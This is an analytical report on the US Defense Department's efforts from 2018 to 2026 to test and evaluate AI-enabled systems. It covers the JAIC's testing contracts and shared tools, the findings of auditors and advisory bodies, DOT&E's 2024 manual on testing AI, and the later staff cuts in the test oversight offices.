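The commission's advice on continuous testing made the least progress. In August 2022 Elliott described testing after deployment as a new addition to the CDAO's research. He listed basic questions, such as what instruments a fielded system needs for monitoring and which interventions suit which circumstances. For the hypothetical vehicle detector, someone would have to decide how many false alarms should trigger retraining and how many should lead the unit to switch it off.

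The National Academies repeated the commission's recommendation in 2023 and found that the Department of the Air Force had not given AI testing the priority it had historically given other testing. The department had not put the necessary test frameworks into use or built up a department-wide group of AI experts.

### A list of 79 companies

The JAIC's most concrete step toward testing at scale was a set of contracts. On February 11, 2021, the Army's contracting office at Rock Island, acting for the JAIC, invited companies to compete for blanket purchase agreements in AI testing. Under such an agreement, the government settles general terms with an approved supplier once, and offices then place separate orders as they need them.

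Pinelis wanted the agreements to help new technology cross the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a product that troops use. According to Nextgov, she told a webinar that vendors needed a connection to the troops, and said "that connection is funding and that connection is a contract vehicle". The agreements supplied the contract vehicle, but an office that wanted a test still had to find the money.

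| | Plan, February 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 15 to 25 | 79 |
| Date of award | July 2021 | January 2022, announced in February |
| Overall ceiling | $249.5 million | About $249 million |
| Ordering period | Five years | Until January 2027, after an extension |

The figures for the plan come from Edwards's (2021) report on the solicitation in the trade publication GovCon Wire. The JAIC announced that 44 of the winners were small businesses and 35 were large, and GovCon Wire repeated these numbers in *JAIC Announces Selection of 79 Vendors for AI Test & Evaluation BPA*.

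Pinelis had listed 15 categories of service. An office with the vehicle detector could order labeled video, a test harness, and a trial with analysts, each from a different company. It could also hire a team to try to fool the model with camouflage. The categories included operational testing, but ordering it would not replace the service test agencies' independent evaluation of a major program.

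CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services*, an undated flyer from after the merger, describes how an office orders these services. The office contacts Tradewind, the department's marketplace for AI, and CDAO specialists help it write requirements and research the market. The office then submits the order, and the specialists help with intellectual property rights and administration. The CDAO expected the process to take less than 90 days.

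That is quick for the Pentagon, but a program that retrained its model every month could produce three new versions before the testers started work. Such a program would do better to order repeated tests over a year than a single test of one version.

The JAIC presented its selection of 79 companies as an increase in competition. Having so many winners also made a place on the list less informative, because a program manager who knew little about AI still had to work out which companies could test it well. The JAIC wanted the agreements to provide independent and unbiased assessments, but some AI testing companies also build AI. A buyer would have to check that the company testing a model had not built it and was not competing with its builder.

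According to the JAIC, the agreements would also establish evaluation criteria, performance metrics, standards and best practices. Contracts can establish these only if every order uses the same ones. For example, if one company counts a detection as correct when the predicted and actual bounding boxes overlap by half, and another requires three-quarters, the department can't compare their results.

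### Why a ceiling is not spending

The $249 million ceiling was the most that offices could order under the agreements. The government committed money only when an office placed an order, not when it signed the agreements. If a test of the vehicle detector cost $400,000, for example, the ceiling would cover more than 600 such tests.

The JAIC also mentioned a ceiling of up to $15 million for each agreement. Seventy-nine agreements at $15 million each would come to

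79 × 15 = $1,185 million

which is almost five times the overall ceiling. Neither figure was a budget. Spread evenly over five years, the overall ceiling would allow about $50 million of orders a year, compared with a total JAIC budget of $278 million in fiscal 2021.

The JAIC signed blanket purchase agreements with six companies in 2020 and 2021 to supply AI specialists, including operational test engineers. By October 2021 the department had committed about $8.1 million under these agreements, according to GAO.

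Neither the award notice nor the CDAO's flyer gives a total for orders under the testing agreements. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073 Blanket Purchase Agreement*, a page in a commercial database, shows no money committed under the agreement with Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, as of April 2025, more than three years after the award. This does not establish the total, because Scale AI was one of 79 companies, others may have received orders, and commercial databases can miss transactions. A reliable total would require adding up the orders under all 79 agreements in the government's own spending records.

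The same page shows that the government extended the ordering period from January 2026 to January 2027. The extension brought the agreement up to the five years in the original plan, so it isn't necessarily a sign of demand.

There was also little to force anyone to place an order. Officials told GAO that the department did not plan to make its AI test tools mandatory. The JAIC wanted to attract users with simple tools, without stifling the services' existing expertise. A mandatory tool would have suited some of the 685 very different projects poorly. But the projects that most needed outside testers were probably those whose managers did not realize it, and those managers were the least likely to volunteer.

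### A factory for testing models

The JAIC also planned test infrastructure that programs could share. In October 2021 Pinelis listed a "T&E Factory", which the JAIC was developing with the Test Resource Management Center, and a supply of test data, on which the two were working with Virginia Tech. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers and program managers, was working with the center on testing autonomy.

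The factory was a collection of software, and by August 2022 Elliott listed four tools as its current capability: the Themis and VORTEX test harnesses, DARPA's Armory for simulated attacks, and XAITK, a toolkit from DARPA's research on explaining AI. Themis and VORTEX came from suppliers already working on defense video programs, so the JAIC and CDAO had partly gathered existing work under one name. This was sensible because a third harness for video models would probably have added little.

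XAITK produces saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer. One way to make such a map is to cover one patch of the picture at a time and record how the score changes. Suppose the vehicle detector gives a picture a score of 0.90. Covering the truck lowers the score only to 0.85, but covering the tire tracks behind it lowers the score to 0.20. The detector has learned to find tracks, and it will probably miss a truck parked on concrete. This check could have exposed the classifiers that learned to separate bright pictures from dark ones. It doesn't give an error rate, and a sensible-looking map doesn't prove the model will be right on the next picture.

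Elliott wrote that the factory's resources focused on testing algorithms, the first of the JAIC's four test steps. This is the easiest step to share because any video model can take the same files as input. Each drone has its own processor and radio link, and each unit has its own analysts, so programs had to do more of the later testing themselves.

He also renamed the shared infrastructure the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). He envisioned tools that would work together and cover many types of model, task and computing environment. A tester could then run Armory's attacks through Themis and send the failures to XAITK without writing software to connect the three tools.

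Test data are harder to share than software. Officials told GAO that the data programs described as available were usually raw and unlabeled. The JAIC planned another set of agreements, for early 2022, that would let offices pay companies to label and organize data that the government would own. Government ownership would help testers who could not get a contractor's data. But test data lose their value once developers have trained on them, so the department would have to keep some labeled data out of the sets it shared with developers.

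All of this was supposed to connect to the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's cloud platform, which began initial operations in March 2021. By July, after four months, it had 100 users and seven projects, equal to about 1 percent of the number of projects in the inventory. The Army had begun building its own platform, Coeus, before the JAIC's was ready.

### Seven aims for a roadmap

Pinelis wrote that spreading AI testing across the department would take "policy and coordination". The JAIC could offer coordination but had little power over test policy, so it was drafting a roadmap with DOT&E, which did. The roadmap had seven aims:

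1. test systems throughout their lives, from first design to retirement
2. improve test methods and develop new ones
3. invest in infrastructure, data tools and other common solutions
4. set up systematic processes and common architectures
5. build a workforce that knows both AI and testing
6. form lasting partnerships with other agencies, industry, universities and allies
7. use the research, frameworks and partnerships on unsolved problems, such as testing for ethics, cybersecurity and the use of simulation

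The list covers most of what DOT&E and the outside advisers had found missing. As Pinelis presented it, though, it had no deadlines, costs or responsible officials, and it did not rank the aims. Their order matters because a program can't follow a common process for testing throughout a system's life until it has trained staff and somebody has worked out when a retrained model needs a new test.

The staff shortage continued. The JAIC had planned to train testers on how AI fails and to expand pilot courses through October 2022. In June 2022, an official in charge of AI testing still expected trouble finding more qualified staff, according to FedScoop's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*. The purchase agreements could bring in contractors, but the government needed people who could judge the quality of the contractors' tests.

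Elliott's August 2022 slides reused much of Pinelis's material but left out the joint roadmap. This omission doesn't show that the two offices had dropped the roadmap. DOT&E had issued its own strategy in June, one aim of which was to test changing systems continuously.

### What the auditors found

GAO completed two reviews of defense AI in February 2022, one on weapon systems and a restricted one on strategy, the inventory and cooperation between offices. Neither was mainly about testing. GAO concluded in the weapons review that it was "too soon" to assess the department's remedies, because the department had introduced them in 2021 or expected to do so within two years.

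A JAIC official told the auditors that the center had recently begun to translate the department's ethical principles into testable requirements and had no estimate of when it would finish. The department had adopted the principles two years earlier.

GAO also found that most of the department's advanced AI for combat was still in development. Of the projects in the inventory, 88 percent came from research and development budgets, and 17 of the 88 major weapon programs had a clearly identified AI project. So most systems had not yet reached the operational tests that DOT&E oversees. This gave the department some time to prepare and may explain a lack of early orders for test services. The few combat systems already in use included Project Maven's models.

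Some officials in the research and engineering office told GAO that the department was just starting to explore deep learning and had no deep learning networks in operation. Yet the California Air National Guard had used the JAIC's wildfire model, a neural network, through the 2021 fire season. The officials may have meant something narrower, or may not have counted a Guard project.

In the restricted review, GAO recommended guidance defining the department's goals for AI and including measures of progress, and the department agreed. GAO also recommended a high-level plan for the Joint Common Foundation with all its requirements and milestones. Both would have helped with testing. For instance, the department could have used the measures of progress to check whether test methods were spreading as Pinelis had predicted.

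The Pentagon's acquisition office told the auditors that it was adjusting the software acquisition pathway, the department's faster route for buying software, to add automated testing and require a data strategy for AI projects. Unlike the JAIC's voluntary tools, a rule in the pathway would apply to every AI program that used it.

### From the JAIC to the CDAO

On December 8, 2021, the Deputy Secretary of Defense created the position of Chief Digital and AI Officer, effective February 1, 2022. The officer's organization, the CDAO, would replace the JAIC and be fully operational by June 1. The JAIC announced its 79 testing agreements in February, the month the CDAO opened.

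The testing work survived the merger largely intact. Elliott presented the same test steps, frameworks and lines of research as Pinelis, and the CDAO took over the purchase agreements. He also kept her argument about "asymmetric advantage", but applied it to "AI assurance", a new heading that combined testing with the office's work on responsible AI. Its goal was "justified confidence" that a system meets its requirements and supports the mission ethically, which he wrote as a formula:

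Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence

The arrangement matches the logic of an assurance case. It also put the people responsible for the principles in the same group as the people who had to test for them, which could help finish the testable requirements. One risk is that a combined judgment could obscure a system's poor detection rate if its ethics documents were complete.

The CDAO had a wider remit than the JAIC because it covered data and analytics as well as AI. Elliott's slide of its priorities for 2022 included a responsible AI "ecosystem", a larger data repository and a campaign to improve staff skills, but did not mention testing by name. The CDAO's functions now included leading the department's AI policy, which gave the testing group a better route to binding rules than the JAIC had. DOT&E kept its legal power to approve operational test plans, so the two offices still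 had to work together.

### The developmental testers look ahead

The developmental test office asked MITRE, which had assessed the department's AI testing for the Defense Innovation Board in 2019, to describe what a good test system would look like in the future. MITRE's short summary, *Future State of Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2022), warned of a "tidal wave" of AI-enabled systems.

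MITRE's complaints were familiar by then. Training data were scarce, which also limited testing. The infrastructure for building and testing AI was not readily available when and where people needed it. Security work and user involvement had to continue throughout a system's life. Statistical measures were useful but did not show how AI helped with a mission.

In 2019 MITRE found that the department lacked tools for validating machine learning models. By September 2022 the CDAO had four tools, at least for testing models on their own. Part of the problem had therefore shifted from inventing tools to getting them, along with suitable data and computers, to the people who needed them. MITRE gave no figures for how many programs lacked access.

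MITRE wrote that the department "does not yet put urgency on" rules for testing AI, but that "the tide is turning". The views were MITRE's own, but the office that handled developmental testing policy sponsored the work and let MITRE publish them. In that office's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) wanted developmental testers to make sure that a system was testable in principle and that a program could assemble a workable set of tests for it.

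## What had been built by the end of 2022, judged by later evidence

By the end of 2022, the department had been promising for almost three years to test all of its AI. The table below shows what it had for doing so. "In use" means people relied on it in real projects, and "in trial" means they were using an early version to see whether it worked. "Planned" means it was intended, or was offered but nobody is known to have taken it up. "Absent" means no public document from the time shows it.

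| | End of 2022 | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on testing in general | In use | Directive 3000.09 and Instruction 5000.89 covered AI without mentioning it |
| Binding rules written for testing AI | Absent | DOT&E was still working on guidelines, and the Army was asking for a policy |
| Guidance | In trial | The CDAO had test frameworks on slides; the Defense Innovation Unit used worksheets in its own projects |
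| Tools for testing models | In use | Several video programs used test harnesses |
| Tools for testing whole systems | Planned | The CDAO's shared tools focused on algorithms |
| Shared infrastructure | In trial | The JAIC's cloud platform had seven projects in July 2021; the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) was a plan for connecting tools |
| Contracts for AI specialists | In use | The department had committed about $8.1 million by October 2021 |
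| Contracts for test services | Planned | 79 companies had signed agreements, with no published total of orders |
| Trained staff | In trial | The JAIC had pilot courses; an official expected trouble finding testers |
| Published tests of fielded systems | Absent | The JAIC gave no field error rates for its wildfire, engine or maintenance-record tools |

The mark for test services may look harsh, since the agreements existed. But an agreement tests nothing until an office places an order.

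"Absent" in the last row means that no outsider could look up how often these products were wrong in service, though they may still have been tested.

Much of this evidence comes from the people doing the work, who had reasons to stress their progress when reporting on it and their needs when asking for money. Later studies, rules and staffing figures provide a check on their accounts.

### An outside look at the Air Force

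The Air Force asked the National Academies to study how it tested AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. The committee, which reported in 2023, heard from leaders of the Air Force's test organizations, an official from DOT&E, companies that built test tools for the department, NVIDIA's self-driving safety team, and a group drafting an international safety standard. It also wrote a case study of Project Maven. The study relied on people's accounts of how they tested, and the committee complained that the lack of formal guidance made their methods hard to assess.

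The committee's main finding was that the Air Force tested AI through "ad hoc and bespoke" procedures. Most of the projects it reviewed followed sound commercial practice, but a method made for one project is hard to reuse on the next, and two projects that invent their own measures can't easily compare results. The committee thought the Air Force was no further behind than most of the government, and expected it to catch up fairly quickly if its leaders gave AI testing money, people and attention.

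The National Academies committee's findings on rules agree with the table. DOT&E had not published formal guidance on testing AI, and the committee read Instruction 5000.89 as offering only "guiding principles" for AI. The CDAO was writing AI test playbooks and passing its frameworks to DOT&E. The committee advised the Air Force to adopt these until official guidance arrived.

The committee also confirmed the split between the two rows on tools. One developer, working on Project Maven, had cut the time needed to evaluate a vendor's model from months to hours. Cutting an evaluation from three months to eight hours would let a program judge a version every working day instead of four a year, so this part of the test could easily keep up with monthly retraining. But such tools measured only a model's accuracy in isolation, and the committee found them "very biased toward computer vision". They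 did not show what happened once the model was connected to a sensor and a radio and used by an analyst.

Staffing was weaker than "in trial" suggests, at least in the Air Force. One speaker told the committee that Air Force testers were "not classically trained" for this kind of work. In 2022 the service had given a second job, chief of AI test and operations, to the commander of its 96th Operations Group, a test unit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The committee welcomed the appointment but found that the commander lacked the authority to change practice across the service, as did everyone else below the Air Force secretary and the two service chiefs.

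The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had not yet acquired modern AI through a major acquisition program, which helps to explain the empty last row. The Air Force's AI projects were research, demonstrations, prototypes, or upgrades to systems already in service. DOT&E's legal duty to report before full production applies to major programs, so the usual occasion for an independent report on a learned component had hardly arisen in the Air Force. The DOT&E official told the committee that the department had very few operational uses of AI, if any, and that there were almost no earlier military studies of testing it.

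The committee also took a position on retraining, which Guertin's 2022 strategy had left open. It agreed with DOT&E that the military should run an operational test before fielding any substantive update to a system with a critical mission, especially one that can cause lethal effects. It called this a "mini-OT", which might use a digital twin, and expected the amount of testing to depend on how much had changed. But it is hard to tell which updates are "substantive", because nobody knows how much a retrained model has changed until someone tests it. The same problem applies to "material" changes in Instruction 5000.89.

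The study covers only the Air Force and Space Force. It is strong evidence about rules and tools meant for the whole department, but weaker evidence about training and practice in the Army and Navy.

### Still prototypes in October 2023

DOT&E's own account supports the same conclusion. On October 18, 2023, its chief AI officer, Alexander, warned that the services might field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out an adequate test. By then, according to Pinelis's timeline, the new methods should have been about to spread across the whole department.

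The gaps Alexander named were basic. DOT&E was still working out what counts as an adequate test of an AI-enabled system and what to require of systems that change over time, perhaps while in use. It lacked measures for the ethical principles. It had long used teams of mock attackers to test ordinary networks, but still had to decide what they should do to a system that contains AI.

The office had started work on all of this. It was drafting a single risk-based framework and planned to try it first on an unmanned underwater vehicle. It had also picked other pilot cases, including a light robotic combat vehicle and electronic warfare. Its test harness was a "prototype environment" for turning research into usable tools and trying out policy. One slide about planning the framework included the question "Why have previous efforts failed?" but did not name them.

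Alexander was appealing for partners, so she had a reason to stress what was missing. But she was describing unfinished work in her own office, which had the power to reject test plans. If that office was still defining an adequate AI test in late 2023, program managers had no official definition to work from in late 2022.

### What the dates of later guidance prove

| Date | Document | Must testers follow it? |
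|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Revised Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| May 2024 | Four CDAO test frameworks announced | No |
| December 2024 | DOT&E's Manual 5000.101 on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Yes |
| February 2025 | Guidebook on developmental tests of AI-enabled systems | No |
| September 2025 | Guidebook on developmental tests of autonomous systems | No |

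Showing that a document was missing in 2022 takes more evidence than a later publication date, because the department often reissues its rules. A manual from 2024, for example, could have replaced one from 2019. The additional evidence differs slightly for each kind of document.

There is good evidence that the Defense Department had no binding rules for operational testing of machine learning by the end of 2022. The front page of *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, lists no earlier manual that it cancels or replaces, and the National Academies had looked for formal guidance from DOT&E and found none. Behler had reported in December 2018, six years before the manual took effect, that standards for testing autonomy in weapons were in development.

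The CDAO frameworks are a different case, because most of their content predated their publication. CDAO (2024) announced separate frameworks for testing the model, its integration into a system, its use by people, and its performance in operations. Pinelis had presented the same four steps in October 2021, along with the same five qualities for integration testing, from functionality to security, in the same order. The guidance therefore existed in outline in 2022, but it was available mainly to testers who knew whom to ask. The outline was two and a half years old by the time others could download the guidance.

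The department had no detailed testing guidance in 2022, and by the CDAO's own description, such guidance was still to come in May 2024. The CDAO called its frameworks a "first step" and promised guidebooks, "codebooks" and studies of special subjects. A tester with only an outline knows to check whether a model still works when conditions change, but not which changes to try, how many cases of each to collect, or what to do with a poor result.

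Developmental testers got detailed advice before they got a binding instruction of their own. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, distinguish instructions and manuals, which set requirements, from guidebooks, which explain how to meet them. The slides show a new instruction on developmental testing only as a future document. The September 2025 guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) still lists Instruction 5000.89 among the policies behind it, so developmental testers were still working under that general instruction from 2020. An undated web page from the developmental test office, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

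JATIC, the CDAO's 2022 plan for test tools that work together, is harder to trace. The December 2024 manual told the CDAO to coordinate common test tools and infrastructure with DOT&E and the research and engineering office, which suggests that this coordination was still needed. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit was seeking a harness that could test any contractor's AI. The request is some evidence that no finished, general harness was in wide use, but it does not show that JATIC had failed, since the unit may have wanted something for newer kinds of model.

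### What the binding manual requires

Manual 5000.101 addresses several complaints DOT&E itself had made since 2018. It requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and continue after fielding. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its users, and must look for emergent behavior. They must also consider the five ethical principles, including "reliable," when they judge whether a system is effective and suitable.

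The rules on data are the most concrete part. Developers train the model on one set of examples and tune it on another. They share a third set with the testers so that both sides can confirm they get the same scores. Developers never see the fourth, independent set, which shares no examples with the other three. It must represent operations, include some inputs unlike the training data, and grow over time.

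This is a large improvement on leaving each program to decide, and it deals with the way repeated testing on the same frames flatters a model. But the independent set has two jobs that pull against each other. Suppose the vehicle detector finds 95 percent of vehicles in familiar scenes and 60 percent in unfamiliar ones. If half of the vehicles in the independent set are in unfamiliar scenes, its overall recall is

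0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775

If only 5 percent of the vehicles it meets in service are in unfamiliar scenes, the recall there is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.933

Including more unusual cases in a test set makes it better for finding weaknesses but worse for predicting average performance. Testers can use the same data for both purposes if they report results on unusual and ordinary cases separately. A single overall score would hide the proportion of unusual cases.

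The manual as issued also has a large, deliberate gap. It focuses on supervised learning, "the most mature area" for such tests, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. DOT&E promised to update it when test procedures for these had matured. The exclusion accurately reflected the state of the methods, but the department's use of AI expanded beyond what the manual covers. For a report in October 2026, GAO examined uses that included automatic target recognition, which the manual covers, and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks in several steps and usually relies on generative models.

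The manual also directed the CDAO to issue policy on how to define requirements that show whether a system follows the ethical principles, and how to make those requirements testable. The JAIC had already begun that work by early 2022, and the revised Directive 3000.09 had assigned it again in 2023.

### Where the old methods were good enough

Not everyone thought AI had broken the department's test methods. At Congress's request, a Defense Science Board task force reviewed military testing as a whole. Its August 2024 *Report on Test and Evaluation* (Defense Science Board, 2024) sorted AI systems by how quickly they have to change.

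| Example | Time to update | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an enemy's major vehicles | Long, because vehicles and sensors change slowly | Testers examine each version themselves |
| Countering improvised bombs | Days or hours | Automated tests, with testers reviewing the overall results |
| Electronic warfare that adapts to an enemy's signals | Too short for a person to react | Limits on inputs and outputs, tested before use, with a warning when inputs are unfamiliar |

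The board judged existing test processes "generally adequate" for target recognition. A year earlier, the National Academies committee had written that the established processes were not designed for AI and "consequently fail". The two bodies disagreed less than these quotations suggest, because the committee was thinking of models that need constant retraining, and the board agreed that a rigid approach tied to program milestones would not work for those.

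The number of trials a system needs each year depends on how often it changes. Under the zero-failure formula, showing 99.9 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 trials for each version, all without a failure. A recognizer that engineers update every three years needs about 1,000 trials a year, which a test range and a stock of recorded video can supply. A bomb jammer with a new version every day would need almost 1.1 million a year, which only an automated test could run.

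The board's confidence depends on having training data for different environments, with and without objects that could confuse the system, and on testers being able to measure the rates of correct identification and false alarms. These conditions did not always hold, and MITRE was still reporting a shortage of data in September 2022. An enemy can also shorten the update time without buying anything new, by repainting vehicles or covering them with nets. Still, the board seems right about models that recognize well-photographed vehicles, the sort of model the test harnesses of 2022 were built for.

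This undermines the excuse that results are missing because the department lacked test methods. It had no methods for swarms or for systems that learn in the field, but existing methods were enough to report how often a frozen video model missed a truck.

### Fewer people to apply the rules

On May 27, 2025, less than six months after DOT&E's manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization that cut most of the office's staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the office would be limited to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

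The office had been authorized 126 civilian positions and had filled 106 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorized positions had partly recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office also oversaw fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the programs removed from oversight had ended or merged, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee others.

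| | Before the cut | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Programs per position | 2.1 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

(The last two columns use the fiscal 2025 list of 173 programs. The positions include administrative staff, so the load on each person who reviewed programs was heavier.)

The remaining reviewers told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs in fields they did not know, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. Breaking Defense reported that electronic warfare was one of the fields short of expertise. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E had singled out that field as one where systems that learn were starting to appear.

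GAO did not assess AI testing separately. Its table of positions by field has no row, before or after the cut, for the policy and emerging-technology division that DOT&E set up in 2021, so it does not show what happened to the people who had worked on AI. But applying the manual takes staff. DOT&E has to approve any exception to it for a program on its oversight list, and a reviewer with twice as many programs has less time to check whether a supposedly independent data set really is.

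The order also ended the office's contractor support, including IDA's, and reviewers lost access to IDA's central store of test data for about two months. This was inconvenient for conventional weapons, but learned components need old results and data for comparison after each retraining, and without the archive that comparison could be skipped.

Small, fast projects were already likely to escape DOT&E's attention in 2022, and this gap remained. By February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for prototyping and early fielding. Some reviewers worried that the services would use the pathway to avoid operational tests.

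These figures appear in an August 12, 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Both are Democrats who oppose the cuts, but they took the figures from GAO. They wrote that the department had never shown Congress the analysis behind the reorganization. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties, and in June 2026 the office was studying its own workload.

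In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO from the Deputy Secretary's office to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This put it under the same official as the developmental testers and the Test Resource Management Center, which might make common tools easier to arrange, but the CDAO no longer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. In January 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that put speed first.

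Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO had filled three of the ten authorized positions on its responsible AI staff by February 2026. The department then had 378 recorded uses of AI. The services and agencies do most of the work on each use, but the three staff members still had to answer questions, write guidance and find out whether anyone was following it. GAO recommended in October 2026 that the CDAO act on its staffing needs.

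This later evidence changes the assessment of staff training that was "in trial" in 2022, because a pilot course builds lasting capacity only if its graduates stay. It does not change the record of what existed at the time.

### What secrecy could hide

Some of the missing tests may exist but be classified. The department left classified projects out of its 2021 inventory, and DOT&E kept restricted editions of some of its reports. Project Maven's models were in use, and the developer's harness computed scores for the vendors' models, so those scores must have existed.

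Secrecy can't explain every gap, though. A secret rule on testing would have been useless to the hundreds of unclassified projects that needed one. DOT&E oversees both classified and unclassified programs, yet its official told the National Academies that operational uses were rare. The mark most likely to be wrong is therefore "absent" for tests of fielded systems. Someone with a clearance might change it to "in use, but secret", but even they would probably find more model scores than trials with troops.

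The public record has also shrunk. By July 31, 2026, DOT&E had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website, according to the letter. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that lawmakers were demanding an explanation. The office had published its warnings about AI in those reports from 2018 on, and a member of the public would look there first for a test of an AI-enabled weapon. If no such test can be found in the public record in 2026 or 2027, that will be weaker evidence that none took place than it would have been in 2022.

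### Foundations or paperwork

One can read these years as slow but useful groundwork. The JAIC's four test steps lasted through a merger, a change of leadership and almost three years of drafting, and were published as frameworks. The ethical principles went from a memorandum to a binding test manual. Model evaluation on Project Maven became fast enough for frequent retraining. Few AI-enabled systems were ready for operational tests anyway, so the department had time. Five years passed between the Army's first quick-reaction Q-53 radars and the decision to begin full production of the standard model, even though methods for testing radars already existed.

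A less favorable reading is that the department wrote documents about testing because they were easier to produce than tests. It had principles, a pathway, frameworks, a roadmap and several strategies before it had one public error rate from the field. DOT&E gave up its $10 million for AI test tools because it found nothing convincing to buy. Nobody knows how much the 79 companies sold. Shanahan, who had been the JAIC's first director, still thought the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" for testing AI, even though the center had been working on it for years.

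The work of 2018–2022 laid the groundwork for testing models, producing tools that people used and methods that later testers kept. The case that it did the same for testing whole systems with troops is much less convincing. Methods were not ready for the hard cases, such as electronic warfare that adapts in real time. But the department could have used ordinary statistics, without a new manual, to measure and publish the field performance of the software that corrected maintenance codes and of a frozen model that found fires in video.

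Frameworks that take years to come into use need people to keep working on them in the meantime, and by 2026 the two offices that had arguably done the most to build them were short of staff. The strongest evidence that the early work was useful groundwork would be a single public operational test report on an AI-enabled system, as frank as the one on the Q-53.
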